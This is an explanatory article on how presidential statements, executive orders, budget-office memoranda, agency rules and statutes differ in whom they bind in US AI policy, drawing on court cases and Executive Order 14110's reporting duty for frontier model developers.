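# Presidential statements and formal legal instruments in US AI policy

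## Statements, orders, rules and statutes: whom each one binds

US presidents make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by speaking and posting online, signing orders to the executive branch, and occasionally signing laws passed by Congress. Their budget office also sends instructions to agencies, and agencies write regulations. News reports often don't distinguish between these, but lawyers do, because each has a different source of power and binds different people. People therefore often ask whether AI companies are legally required to do something when the president says they must.

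A president's statement alone usually does not bind a private company. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and a company generally owes the federal government a duty only under a statute, a regulation issued under a statute, or a contract the company has signed. Presidents can command the executive branch on their own authority. That power is considerable because the executive branch buys, licenses, inspects and prosecutes, but it is not a power to command companies.

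*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how, on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page safety pact that he called "morally binding". The same day he signed an executive order telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" in official usage, and he called on Congress to put the new term into law. He could order federal employees to use the new term, but he needed Congress to change the statutes that use the old one, and he had only a promise from the companies that signed the pact.

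Now suppose a president wants to go further and require every company to submit any frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, for government testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would run the tests. Whom the requirement binds depends on which instrument the president uses.

### A statement

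A presidential statement is anything a president says or posts outside a formal instrument. It needs no legal authority, and no law requires anyone to publish it in a particular place. It also puts no duty on developers. If a president announced at a press conference or on social media that no frontier model could be released untested from Monday, a company that released an untested model on Tuesday would break no law. For much the same reason, there is ordinarily nothing to sue over until an official acts on the statement. The president can undo it by saying something else or by dropping the subject.

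The announcement can still affect what developers do. A developer that sells to the government or needs an export license may well decide to comply, and that decision is hard to call entirely free. But the pressure comes from powers that the executive holds under other laws, and those powers have their own limits. If the president also includes an instruction in the announcement ("I am directing the Commerce Department to..."), it starts to look like a directive.

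### A directive or an executive order

A presidential directive is any instruction from the president to executive agencies. The best-known kind is the executive order, which is signed, numbered and published, and rests on the Constitution or a statute. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for Congress, explained that the Constitution does not mention executive orders and that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office. The usual procedure for issuing an order itself comes from an executive order that President John F. Kennedy signed. According to another Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Executive Orders*, orders, memoranda and proclamations have the force of law if they rest on appropriate authority.

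The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that the legal effect of a president's action depends on its substance, whatever the title or style of the document. Randolph Moss, then acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote it in response to a January 2000 question from the White House counsel. He relied on a 1945 opinion in which the department had treated an informal letter from President Franklin Roosevelt, stating the government's policy on strategic materials, as a directive with the force of law. Moss added that a directive, like an executive order, stays in force under the next president unless its text provides otherwise. He also saw no bar to printing a directive in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, where federal law requires executive orders with general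 legal effect to be published.

Nine years later the same office considered the opposite case, an undated four-page memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson to the heads of departments and agencies on the use of polygraphs. It looked like a directive, but nobody had issued it as one or understood it at the time to have legal effect. In the Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009), the office therefore concluded that the memorandum bound no one.

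Under the two opinions, the legal effect of a presidential document depends more on its content and the authority behind it than on its form, though form still helps show whether the president meant to give an order at all. The opinions are the executive branch's legal advice to itself, and courts need not follow them. A letter with the same effect as an executive order can do no more than the order could, and the order might not bind a private company at all.

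The leading case on presidential power, the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), concerned how much an order can do against private companies. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. In less than two months, they won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

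Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". No statute authorized this seizure. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress had also voted down a proposal for emergency seizures of this kind in 1947. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. He noted that Truman's order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules of conduct, and authorized an official to write further regulations. Black concluded that the president was making law, a power that belongs to Congress even in a national emergency.

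Courts today work mostly from a concurring opinion in the case. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, agreed that the seizure was unlawful but thought that a president's powers rise and fall with what Congress has done. He sorted them into three categories, which he called somewhat over-simplified:

- **Congress has authorized the act**, expressly or by implication. The president then has all the power of the office plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
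- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority.** The president must rely on the powers of the office alone, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may hold power over the same subject. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than theory.
- **The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress.** Presidential power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject.

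Jackson put the steel seizure among the acts against Congress's will, because Congress had set out ways for the government to obtain property and Truman had used none of them. The GPO's *Article II* (2022), a chapter of the government's official commentary on the Constitution, traces how the Supreme Court later adopted Jackson's scheme. A president who acts against Congress can still win, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Court upheld the president's position because the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone. It is hard to think of a similar argument for exclusive presidential power over an American company's software releases.

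If the president orders CAISI to offer tests to every developer, CAISI must offer them, but the developers may decline. If the president instead writes "no developer shall release an untested frontier model", that sentence binds developers only if a statute lets the president demand such tests. Without such a statute, the order resembles Truman's, and a developer could refuse to comply and sue the official who tried to enforce it.

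A directive may also fail to bind state governments, as in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Police never told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, that he had a treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. In 2005 President George W. Bush signed a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to that ruling. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties behind the ruling were not domestic law without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make them so by memorandum. The Court acknowledged that Bush had a real foreign policy interest and that the United States had a real international obligation, but held that neither made the memorandum binding on state courts. A president who wanted state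 regulators to enforce the testing duty would face the same objection, probably with a weaker case.

Modern executive orders also end with standard clauses, including one meant to stop people from suing to make the government follow the order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives nobody a "right or benefit" that a court could enforce against the government or its officials. If the president ordered CAISI to finish each test within 30 days and it took 90, a developer with a finished model and no result could not use the order to sue over the delay.

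The clause gives no protection against a suit that attacks the order itself as unlawful, because that plaintiff relies on the Constitution or a statute, not on rights under the order. Another standard clause tells officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and government lawyers sometimes argue that this wording means an order cannot have commanded anything illegal. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in a case about grants to "sanctuary" cities, because the president had plainly ordered officials to withhold money without permission from Congress.

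A later presidential action is enough to undo a directive, but a president does have to take it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who described an order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with".

### A memorandum from the budget office

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises agencies' spending, purchasing and management. Its memoranda bind agencies, and they draw on the president's authority over the agencies and on statutes about budgets, procurement and information technology. OMB usually posts them on the White House website and can replace one with a later memorandum without any public procedure.

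OMB could use a memorandum to impose the testing duty through procurement, by telling agencies not to buy any frontier model that CAISI has not tested. Contracting officers would then write this condition into their contracts, and companies that signed would be contractually bound to have their models tested. A company with no federal customers could ignore it, so the memorandum's reach depends on how many developers want to sell to the government.

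Unlike the president, OMB counts as an agency for purposes of judicial review. In January 2025, nonprofit groups sued over an OMB memorandum that paused federal grants and loans. A judge temporarily blocked the pause the day after the memorandum came out, and OMB withdrew the memorandum a day later.

### An agency rule

The executive branch needs an agency rule to bind every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. An agency can issue a rule only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The procedure comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how agencies act and how courts review their actions.

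Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register and names the legal authority for it. Anyone may then submit comments, typically over a month or two. The agency must consider them, answer the significant ones, and publish a final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip the comments if it shows good cause, such as a real emergency, and the requirement does not cover military and foreign affairs functions. It also does not cover statements that only set out policy or how an agency reads the law, so those statements cannot create new duties for the public.

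Someone injured by the final rule can then ask a court to set it aside. The court checks whether the agency stayed within its statute and followed the procedure. It also checks whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency failed to give sensible reasons that fit the evidence before it.

If the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to submit frontier models to CAISI 30 days before release, it would have to answer public comments in writing. Large developers might raise the security of their model weights, small ones might object to the cost, and somebody would surely ask how the department defines "frontier". A harder problem, which comes earlier, is finding a statute that lets Commerce impose the requirement. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency's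 reading. They also expect clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, so a general mandate to promote standards would probably not be enough. But if Commerce has the authority, a developer that releases an untested model breaks the law and faces whatever penalties the statute provides, which was not true under the announcement, the order or the procurement memorandum.

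To repeal a rule, an agency must issue another rule through the same procedure and give reasons for the change, unless a court or Congress removes the original first.

### Why it matters who makes the decision

The APA lets courts review "final agency action". The requirements that the action be final and that an agency take it have both prevented courts from reviewing presidential decisions under the Act.

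*Franklin v. Massachusetts*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1992, concerned the census. The Secretary of Commerce had assigned military personnel overseas to particular states, which moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. A district court found the method arbitrary, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that the Secretary's report was not final, because the president could have it revised before sending the figures to Congress. Sending the figures was a final action, but it was not the act of an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Congress had not named the president in the APA, and the justices would not assume that it meant to subject the president to the law without saying so. Courts may still review whether a president's action is constitutional.

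Plaintiffs soon tried to bring statutory claims under the *Franklin* exception for constitutional ones. In 1991 the Secretary of Defense and an independent commission recommended closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, and President George H. W. Bush approved the full list of closures, which by statute he had to accept or reject whole. The challengers alleged, among other things, that the commission had held closed meetings with the Navy. An appeals court reasoned that a president who accepts a flawed recommendation exceeds his statutory power and so violates the constitutional separation of powers. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that if every claim that a president had exceeded a statute became a constitutional claim, the *Franklin* exception would leave little of the rule. He distinguished *Youngstown* on the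 ground that Truman's lawyers had claimed no statutory authority, so only the Constitution was at issue.

Rehnquist assumed for the sake of argument that courts can sometimes hear, outside the APA, a claim that a president violated a statute. Lawyers call such claims ultra vires, meaning beyond the official's legal power. But he found that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion, as the base closure law did. The challengers objected that this virtually repudiated *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established judicial review. Rehnquist replied that a court also upholds the law when it withholds a remedy that Congress has permissibly ruled out.

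*Constraining the Statutory President* points out that an agency making a binding decision must give the public notice, a chance to comment, and an explanation, and then defend itself in court, while a president exercising power under a statute has none of these obligations. This arrangement can be defended because the president, unlike agency staff, answers to voters. But it means the same decision can face quite different scrutiny depending on whether the president or an agency makes it.

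In most disputes, though, an agency acts at some point, and a court must then decide whether that action is final. The Supreme Court settled the modern test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a case that Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts brought over water for endangered fish. The agency must have finished making its decision, and the action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had issued an opinion on how a federal irrigation project should operate. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but the Court held that it was final because it changed the legal conditions under which that agency could run the project. The reports in *Franklin* and *Dalton* had no such legal effect.

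Under this two-part test, a company cannot sue over a CAISI email inviting it to submit its model, which involves no decision, or over a draft testing standard, which is unfinished. But if the Commerce Department tells a company that it may not release its model until CAISI has cleared it, and that it faces fines if it does, the department has made a final decision and attached consequences to it. The company can then sue the department, even if the department was only following the president's instructions. The steel companies did this when they sued the Secretary of Commerce rather than Truman. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury of its own. A citizen cannot sue merely because they want the government to follow the law, however good the legal argument.

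### A statute

Congress can impose the testing duty directly if both houses pass the same bill and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each house override a veto. Congress cannot bypass this process. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), described in the GPO commentary, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let Congress veto an Attorney General's decision on a deportation without passing a new law.

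A statute binds everyone within its scope, including the president, and the government routinely publishes it. Congress can use a statute to settle matters that the other instruments leave open: which models are covered, who runs the tests, what the fines are, and whether a person harmed by an untested model may sue the developer. Congress can also choose who decides whether to hold a model back, and after *Dalton* that choice affects how a developer can challenge the decision. If Congress gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, the APA applies and a developer can demand reasons in court. If Congress leaves it to the president's discretion, the developer may be left with only constitutional claims. A drafter who wanted speed might therefore prefer to give the decision to the president.

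Only another statute can repeal the duty, although a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. The table compares the five instruments.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Authority it needs | Whom it binds | Publication | Who can sue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | The president | None | Nobody, by itself | No requirement | Usually nobody, until an official acts on it | The president drops or contradicts it |
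| Presidential directive, including an executive order | The president | The Constitution or a statute | Executive agencies; private parties only where the underlying authority reaches them | Required for executive orders with general legal effect; optional for many other directives | Injured parties, on constitutional or some ultra vires grounds, usually against the official who carries it out; no APA suit against the president | Later presidential action, a statute or a court ruling |
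| OMB memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget | The president's authority over agencies, and statutes on budgets and procurement | Agencies; companies through their contracts | Usually on the White House website | Injured parties under the APA, if the memorandum is final and has legal consequences | A new memorandum, a presidential directive, a statute or a court ruling |
| Agency rule | An agency | Power delegated by Congress | Anyone whom the statute lets the agency regulate, and the agency itself | In the Federal Register, normally as a proposal and again in final form | Injured parties, normally under the APA | A new rule, normally by the same procedure; a statute; a court ruling |
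| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress's powers under the Constitution | Everyone within its scope, including the president | Required | The government, to enforce it; private parties where Congress lets them; injured parties who call it unconstitutional | Another statute or a court ruling |

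## How courts treated presidential posts before the AI disputes

The Justice Department concluded that a letter can be a directive because of its content and the authority behind it. By that reasoning, a social media post could be one too. Courts faced that possibility during Donald Trump's first term, when he often announced policy on Twitter before anyone had drafted a formal document. In the main cases of those years, judges used his posts as evidence of why he had acted, or gave them no legal effect. None enforced a post on its own as an order, though an older case about an agency's press release suggests how an informal announcement can become binding.

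### The July 2017 posts on transgender military service

In June 2016, after a year of study, the Defense Department ended its ban on transgender people serving openly. It planned to admit transgender recruits a year later, but Defense Secretary James Mattis postponed this to January 1, 2018. On July 26, 2017, Trump announced in three posts over 13 minutes that the government would no longer let transgender people serve in the military "in any capacity". He cited medical costs and disruption.

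The announcement surprised the Pentagon. The next day, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the forces that there would be "no modifications to the current policy" until Mattis had received the president's direction and issued guidance on carrying it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs says Pentagon has not banned transgender soldiers* (2017). Dunford evidently did not regard the posts as that direction.

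The posts still affected service members. One soldier, identified in court papers as Jane Doe 3, heard colleagues make ugly remarks about transgender people right after the announcement. Another went to work each day wondering whether the Army would discharge her. Current and aspiring service members sued on August 9, before there was a formal document to challenge.

On August 25, 2017, Trump signed a memorandum, *Military Service by Transgender Individuals*, which the Federal Register published five days later. In it he cited his powers as president and commander in chief and gave two Cabinet secretaries dated instructions. They were to keep transgender recruits out beyond January 1, 2018. From March 23, 2018, they were to return to the earlier policy, which authorized discharges, and stop paying for most transition surgery. Defense Secretary Mattis had to submit a plan by February 21, and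 nobody could act against serving members until he had decided how to treat them. He could also advise the president at any time to change the policy, an option that Trump's earlier posts had not mentioned.

The plaintiffs then challenged the memorandum in their complaint, and other service members also sued over it, so the courts did not have to decide whether anyone could sue over a post alone. On October 30, 2017, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the recruitment ban and the discharges in *Doe v. Trump*. The government had argued that the suit was premature because the policy was still under review and Mattis's interim guidance protected people already serving. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly read the posts and the memorandum together and rejected that argument. She reasoned that the head of the military had declared that transgender people would not serve, and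 had then ordered the military to authorize their discharge by a fixed date. She acknowledged that the discharges might never happen, but found a substantial risk of injury, which is enough to sue.

Kollar-Kotelly also used the posts as evidence of motive. Because the policy singled out a group, the government had to show that it served important interests and that those interests were the real reasons for it. Trump's stated reasons contradicted the military's own recent findings. He had also announced the ban abruptly, without the deliberation that normally precedes such a large change. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision about zoning, departures from normal procedure can be evidence of an improper purpose. Kollar-Kotelly did not rest her ruling on the posts alone, and she added that the case would be different if the president had ordered new studies before deciding on a ban.

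Three weeks later, in *Stone v. Trump* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland blocked the limit on surgery as well. The judge wrote that the tweets "did not emerge from a policy review" and doubted that the policy could pass even the most lenient constitutional test.

Mattis then supplied the missing process by consulting a panel of experts, and recommended a policy that disqualified people with a history or diagnosis of gender dysphoria, with limited exceptions. In March 2018 Trump signed a second memorandum, *Military Service by Transgender Individuals* (2018), which let the secretaries adopt their own policies. In it he also revoked the first memorandum and "any other directive I may have made" on the subject. With that wording, he covered the posts without conceding that they had ever been a directive.

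Courts disagreed about whether the 2018 policy on transgender military service was new or a continuation of the 2017 ban. In *Karnoski v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington defined "the Ban" as a single policy that began with the "Twitter Announcement" and continued through the 2018 memorandum. The Supreme Court suspended that court's injunction on January 22, 2019, in an order that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump* places in the wider litigation. Five months later, in *Karnoski v. Trump* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the 2018 policy differed significantly from the 2017 memorandum, in both how it was made and what it said, and sent the case back to the district court. The president's posts had helped the plaintiffs a good deal against the 2017 memorandum, but they helped much less once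 the policy had gone through a formal review.

### The travel ban: a president's words against a formal text

*The Trump Administration and the Breakdown of Intra-Executive Legal Process* argues that skipped internal procedures repeatedly hurt the administration in court, citing the travel ban as another example. In January 2017, Trump barred most travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries. After courts blocked that order, he signed a narrower one in March, which courts also blocked. A federal appeals court upheld one of the injunctions in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Refugee Assistance Project v. Trump*.

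Trump issued the third version of the travel ban as a proclamation in September 2017, after agencies had reviewed how well governments around the world shared information about their travelers. The proclamation restricted entry from eight countries, including North Korea and Venezuela, and did not mention religion.

The challengers relied heavily on Trump's statements. As a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". As president he complained that his earlier order had been "watered down", and he shared anti-Muslim videos on Twitter two months after signing the proclamation. The challengers argued that these statements revealed the proclamation's real purpose, and that this purpose violated the Constitution's ban on religious favoritism.

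In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the proclamation 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts assumed that the Court could consider Trump's statements, but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be understood to rest on a justification other than hostility to Muslims. He found one in the text and in the agencies' review. Congress or earlier administrations had identified the mainly Muslim countries on the list as security risks, the government had dropped three such countries from the restrictions since January 2017, and the proclamation provided for exceptions and waivers. Roberts wrote that the case concerned "the authority of the Presidency itself" as well as the statements of one president.

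Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that a reasonable observer who knew the whole record would conclude that anti-Muslim feeling had driven the policy, and that the review had only repackaged it. She pointed out that the Court had taken a very different approach three weeks earlier, when it ruled for a baker partly because state officials had made hostile remarks about his religion. The baker had refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple.

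The remarks themselves do not easily explain that contrast. Roberts's answer depends on the subject, because courts defer to presidents on the entry of foreigners and on national security, and a statute gave Trump broad power to suspend entry. The ruling therefore leaves room for a judge to give a president's statements considerably more weight in a domestic dispute with no such tradition of deference.

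### Posts about secret documents

A president can declassify information. If a post were enough to declassify documents, anyone who had sought them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, would have a much stronger claim to them.

In July 2017, *The Washington Post* reported that Trump had ended a covert CIA program to arm Syrian rebels. Trump posted that the paper had "fabricated the facts" on his ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The next day, *The New York Times* asked the CIA for its records on the program. The *Times* sued on August 22, and in a letter dated August 23 the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records.

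The New York Times first argued that the president had officially acknowledged the program, so the CIA could no longer hide whether it had records. Courts accept such a claim only if the earlier disclosure was as specific as the information sought, matched it, and came through an official and documented channel. Judge Walker (2020), in *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency*, wrote for a two-to-one majority that Trump's words left "lingering doubts" because he had not mentioned the CIA and might only have been repeating what he thought the newspaper had made up.

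Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He noted that the newspaper had never called the payments massive or dangerous. Only Trump had, and those were "qualities that payments can only have if they exist". Katzmann also stressed that little was at stake, because the CIA would have had to admit only whether it had records and could still have fought to keep their contents secret. He seems right about the plain meaning of Trump's sentence, though the majority had a better point that it didn't mention the CIA. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the majority in a 2021 case about the same post. On whether Trump had acknowledged a program, the judges wrote "Perhaps. Or perhaps not", in a passage quoted in the Department of Justice's *Leopold v. CIA*.

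The *Times* also argued that the post had itself declassified the program's existence. Walker rejected this because declassification, "even by the President, must follow established procedures", and the CIA had sworn that nobody had followed them. But the procedures come from an executive order, and Walker accepted that the power to classify comes mainly from the Constitution. It isn't obvious why a president who plainly meant to declassify something would have to follow rules that presidents write for their subordinates, although Walker had already found that this post was unclear.

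On October 6, 2020, Trump posted that he had "fully authorized the total Declassification of any & all documents" about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and added "No redactions!" *Trump's Promise To Declassify Russia Documents Wasn't Binding*, by Holmes, reproduces a second post, in which Trump wrote that he had declassified the information "long ago" and that people had been slow to act. BuzzFeed News, CNN and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, were already suing for documents from the investigation. They went back to Judge Reggie Walton to ask for the redacted parts.

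The Justice Department told Walton that the White House had not meant to declassify anything through the posts. Walton rejected this explanation, saying, "It's not the White House that declassifies information, it's the President" (EPIC, 2020). He demanded a sworn statement from someone who had spoken to Trump directly. Four days later, Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, swore in *Declaration of Mark R. Meadows* (2020) that Trump had told him the posts "were not self-executing declassification orders". Meadows said the posts referred to an earlier authorization for the Attorney General to declassify documents during his own review.

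Walton accepted the declaration the next day but complained, according to The Hill's *Judge rules to not release Russia probe documents over Trump tweets*, that a president should use unambiguous words about declassification. Unlike Walker, he asked what the president had intended, and he let the president answer through an aide two weeks after the posts. Anyone who had relied on them in the meantime would have had no remedy.

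### A press release that bound an industry

Pesticide companies were more successful in challenging an informal announcement in *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pesticide residue in food. Companies sometimes gave it studies in which volunteers had taken small doses of a pesticide, and the agency had considered these case by case, with attention to their ethics. In December 2001, it announced in a press release that it was seeking advice from the National Academy of Sciences on the use of such studies. It added that, until it had a policy in place, it "will not consider or rely on any such human studies".

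The industry's trade association sued. EPA argued that the release was only a statement of policy, exempt from notice and comment and from review in court. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed because the wording was unequivocal, changed the agency's established practice, and left EPA's staff no room to consider even a well-conducted study. Companies that needed such evidence to show that their products were safe could no longer use it. The court held that EPA had issued a binding rule without the required procedure, threw the rule out, and restored the case-by-case practice until EPA replaced it lawfully. In 2006, after taking public comments, EPA issued a rule on human studies.

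The decision applies to agencies but not to the president, whom the APA does not cover. A court could, however, treat a Cabinet secretary's post as it treated the press release if the post settled an outside party's rights in the same way.

### What the judges asked

No court has combined these rulings into a single test, but judges repeatedly considered the same few questions. One is whether the words amount to a command. Trump's posts on Syria and Russia read as complaints or reports of things already done. His announcement about transgender troops came closer, but it named no official and set no date, whereas he addressed his February 2026 post about Anthropic to every federal agency. An explicit command isn't essential, though. In its press release, EPA gave no orders but told companies how it would itself decide their cases.

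Judges also look at how officials responded. Dunford's message is good evidence that the 2017 posts changed nothing by themselves, because he wrote it within a day to the people who would have carried out an order. Meadows's declaration is weaker evidence of the same kind, because he wrote it for a court in a case the government wanted to win.

Courts have drawn quite different conclusions from a skipped procedure. For Walker, it meant that no declassification had taken place. In *CropLife*, it meant that EPA had made a rule unlawfully, and in the military cases it was a clue to motive. The difference may lie in who was relying on the announcement. The missing procedure defeated the newspaper's claim when it tried to hold the government to an informal statement, and it counted against EPA when the agency used one against companies. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, but it makes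 sense if procedure is meant to protect people from decisions made too casually.

The most important question is probably whether anyone's legal position has changed, which is also half of the test for final agency action. The pesticide companies could no longer use their evidence as of the day of the press release. Transgender service members had good reason to be afraid after the president's posts of July 26, 2017, but the 2016 policy still protected them. A commander who discharged a soldier the following week for being transgender would have violated that policy, and the posts would probably not have been a defense.

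## Executive Order 14110: signed in 2023, revoked in 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Unlike Trump's Twitter announcements, it had a number, a stated legal basis, named officials and dozens of deadlines, so it was clear that the president meant it as an order. Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025. By then agencies had reported finishing more than a hundred tasks under it, but the one duty it placed on private companies had led only to a survey and a draft rule.

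### Many tasks for agencies and one duty for companies

The order ran to almost 20,000 words. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House subcommittee that it was the third-longest executive order in American history, behind a Truman order that contained the whole manual for courts-martial and Jimmy Carter's update of that manual (Chilson, 2024, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). He counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI divided the text differently and counted 150 requirements.

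Nearly all of the order's requirements were instructions to officials. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) found that Biden had assigned them to more than 50 federal bodies, most often the White House's own offices (25) and the Commerce Department (24). The largest group, 21 requirements, was about hiring AI specialists into government. About 72 percent of all the requirements had fixed deadlines, almost all within a year. *By the Numbers* suggested that Biden may have been in a hurry because a new president could revoke the order.

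Instructions to agencies can still affect companies. Chilson warned software firms not to ignore the guidance documents, because the FTC often cites published best practices when it accuses a company of treating customers unfairly, and courts might use federal testing standards to decide whether a developer was negligent. Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. He relied on emergency economic powers and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024, but proposed rules are not legally binding.

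Section 4.2(a) was more direct. In it, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to "require" reports from AI developers within 90 days.

### How the reporting duty worked

The duty covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has the definition: a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. A developer had to tell the government about:

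- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them

Anyone who acquired or held a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

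It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data center, were linked by fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

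A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. It would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes. Such a cluster would need about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed given in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. That speed assumes a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and without it the number is closer to 100,000.

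A developer could therefore work out in advance whether the reporting duty would apply. Section 4.2(a) did not let Commerce delay or forbid a release. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, the only test results a company had to hand over were from tests it had chosen to run.

Biden cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as his legal authority, the same law that Truman's lawyers had considered too slow for the steel crisis. As Lawfare explains, he relied on Title VII, which contains the Act's power to gather information. He did not use its best-known powers, which let the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first and pay to expand production. Section 705 lets the president obtain reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry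 can support the national defense. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which had passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its export control agency.

BIS already surveyed defense industries under section 705, and it used the same method here. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. The survey bound these companies more than the order did, because the order was addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime under the Act, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

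The Commerce Department did not say which companies received the survey. Nine months later, its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that developers had told the department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The Act makes such answers confidential, so outsiders could not check how complete they were.

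Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a one-time survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The proposal also raised the networking speed at which a cluster had to be reported and left biological models to a separate survey.

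BIS expected the proposed rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year from them. It noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the reports would mostly have concerned future models. The public could comment until October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and BIS never issued a final rule.

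### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics in Congress attacked the order's legal basis as its first deadlines arrived. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as saying, "There's not a national emergency" on AI. At a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing, the chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act overreach and "quite frankly, illegal". She added that because AI was not going away, powers justified by an AI emergency would have no natural end. Attorneys general from 20 states had also written to the Secretary of Commerce that the reporting regime lacked legal authority.

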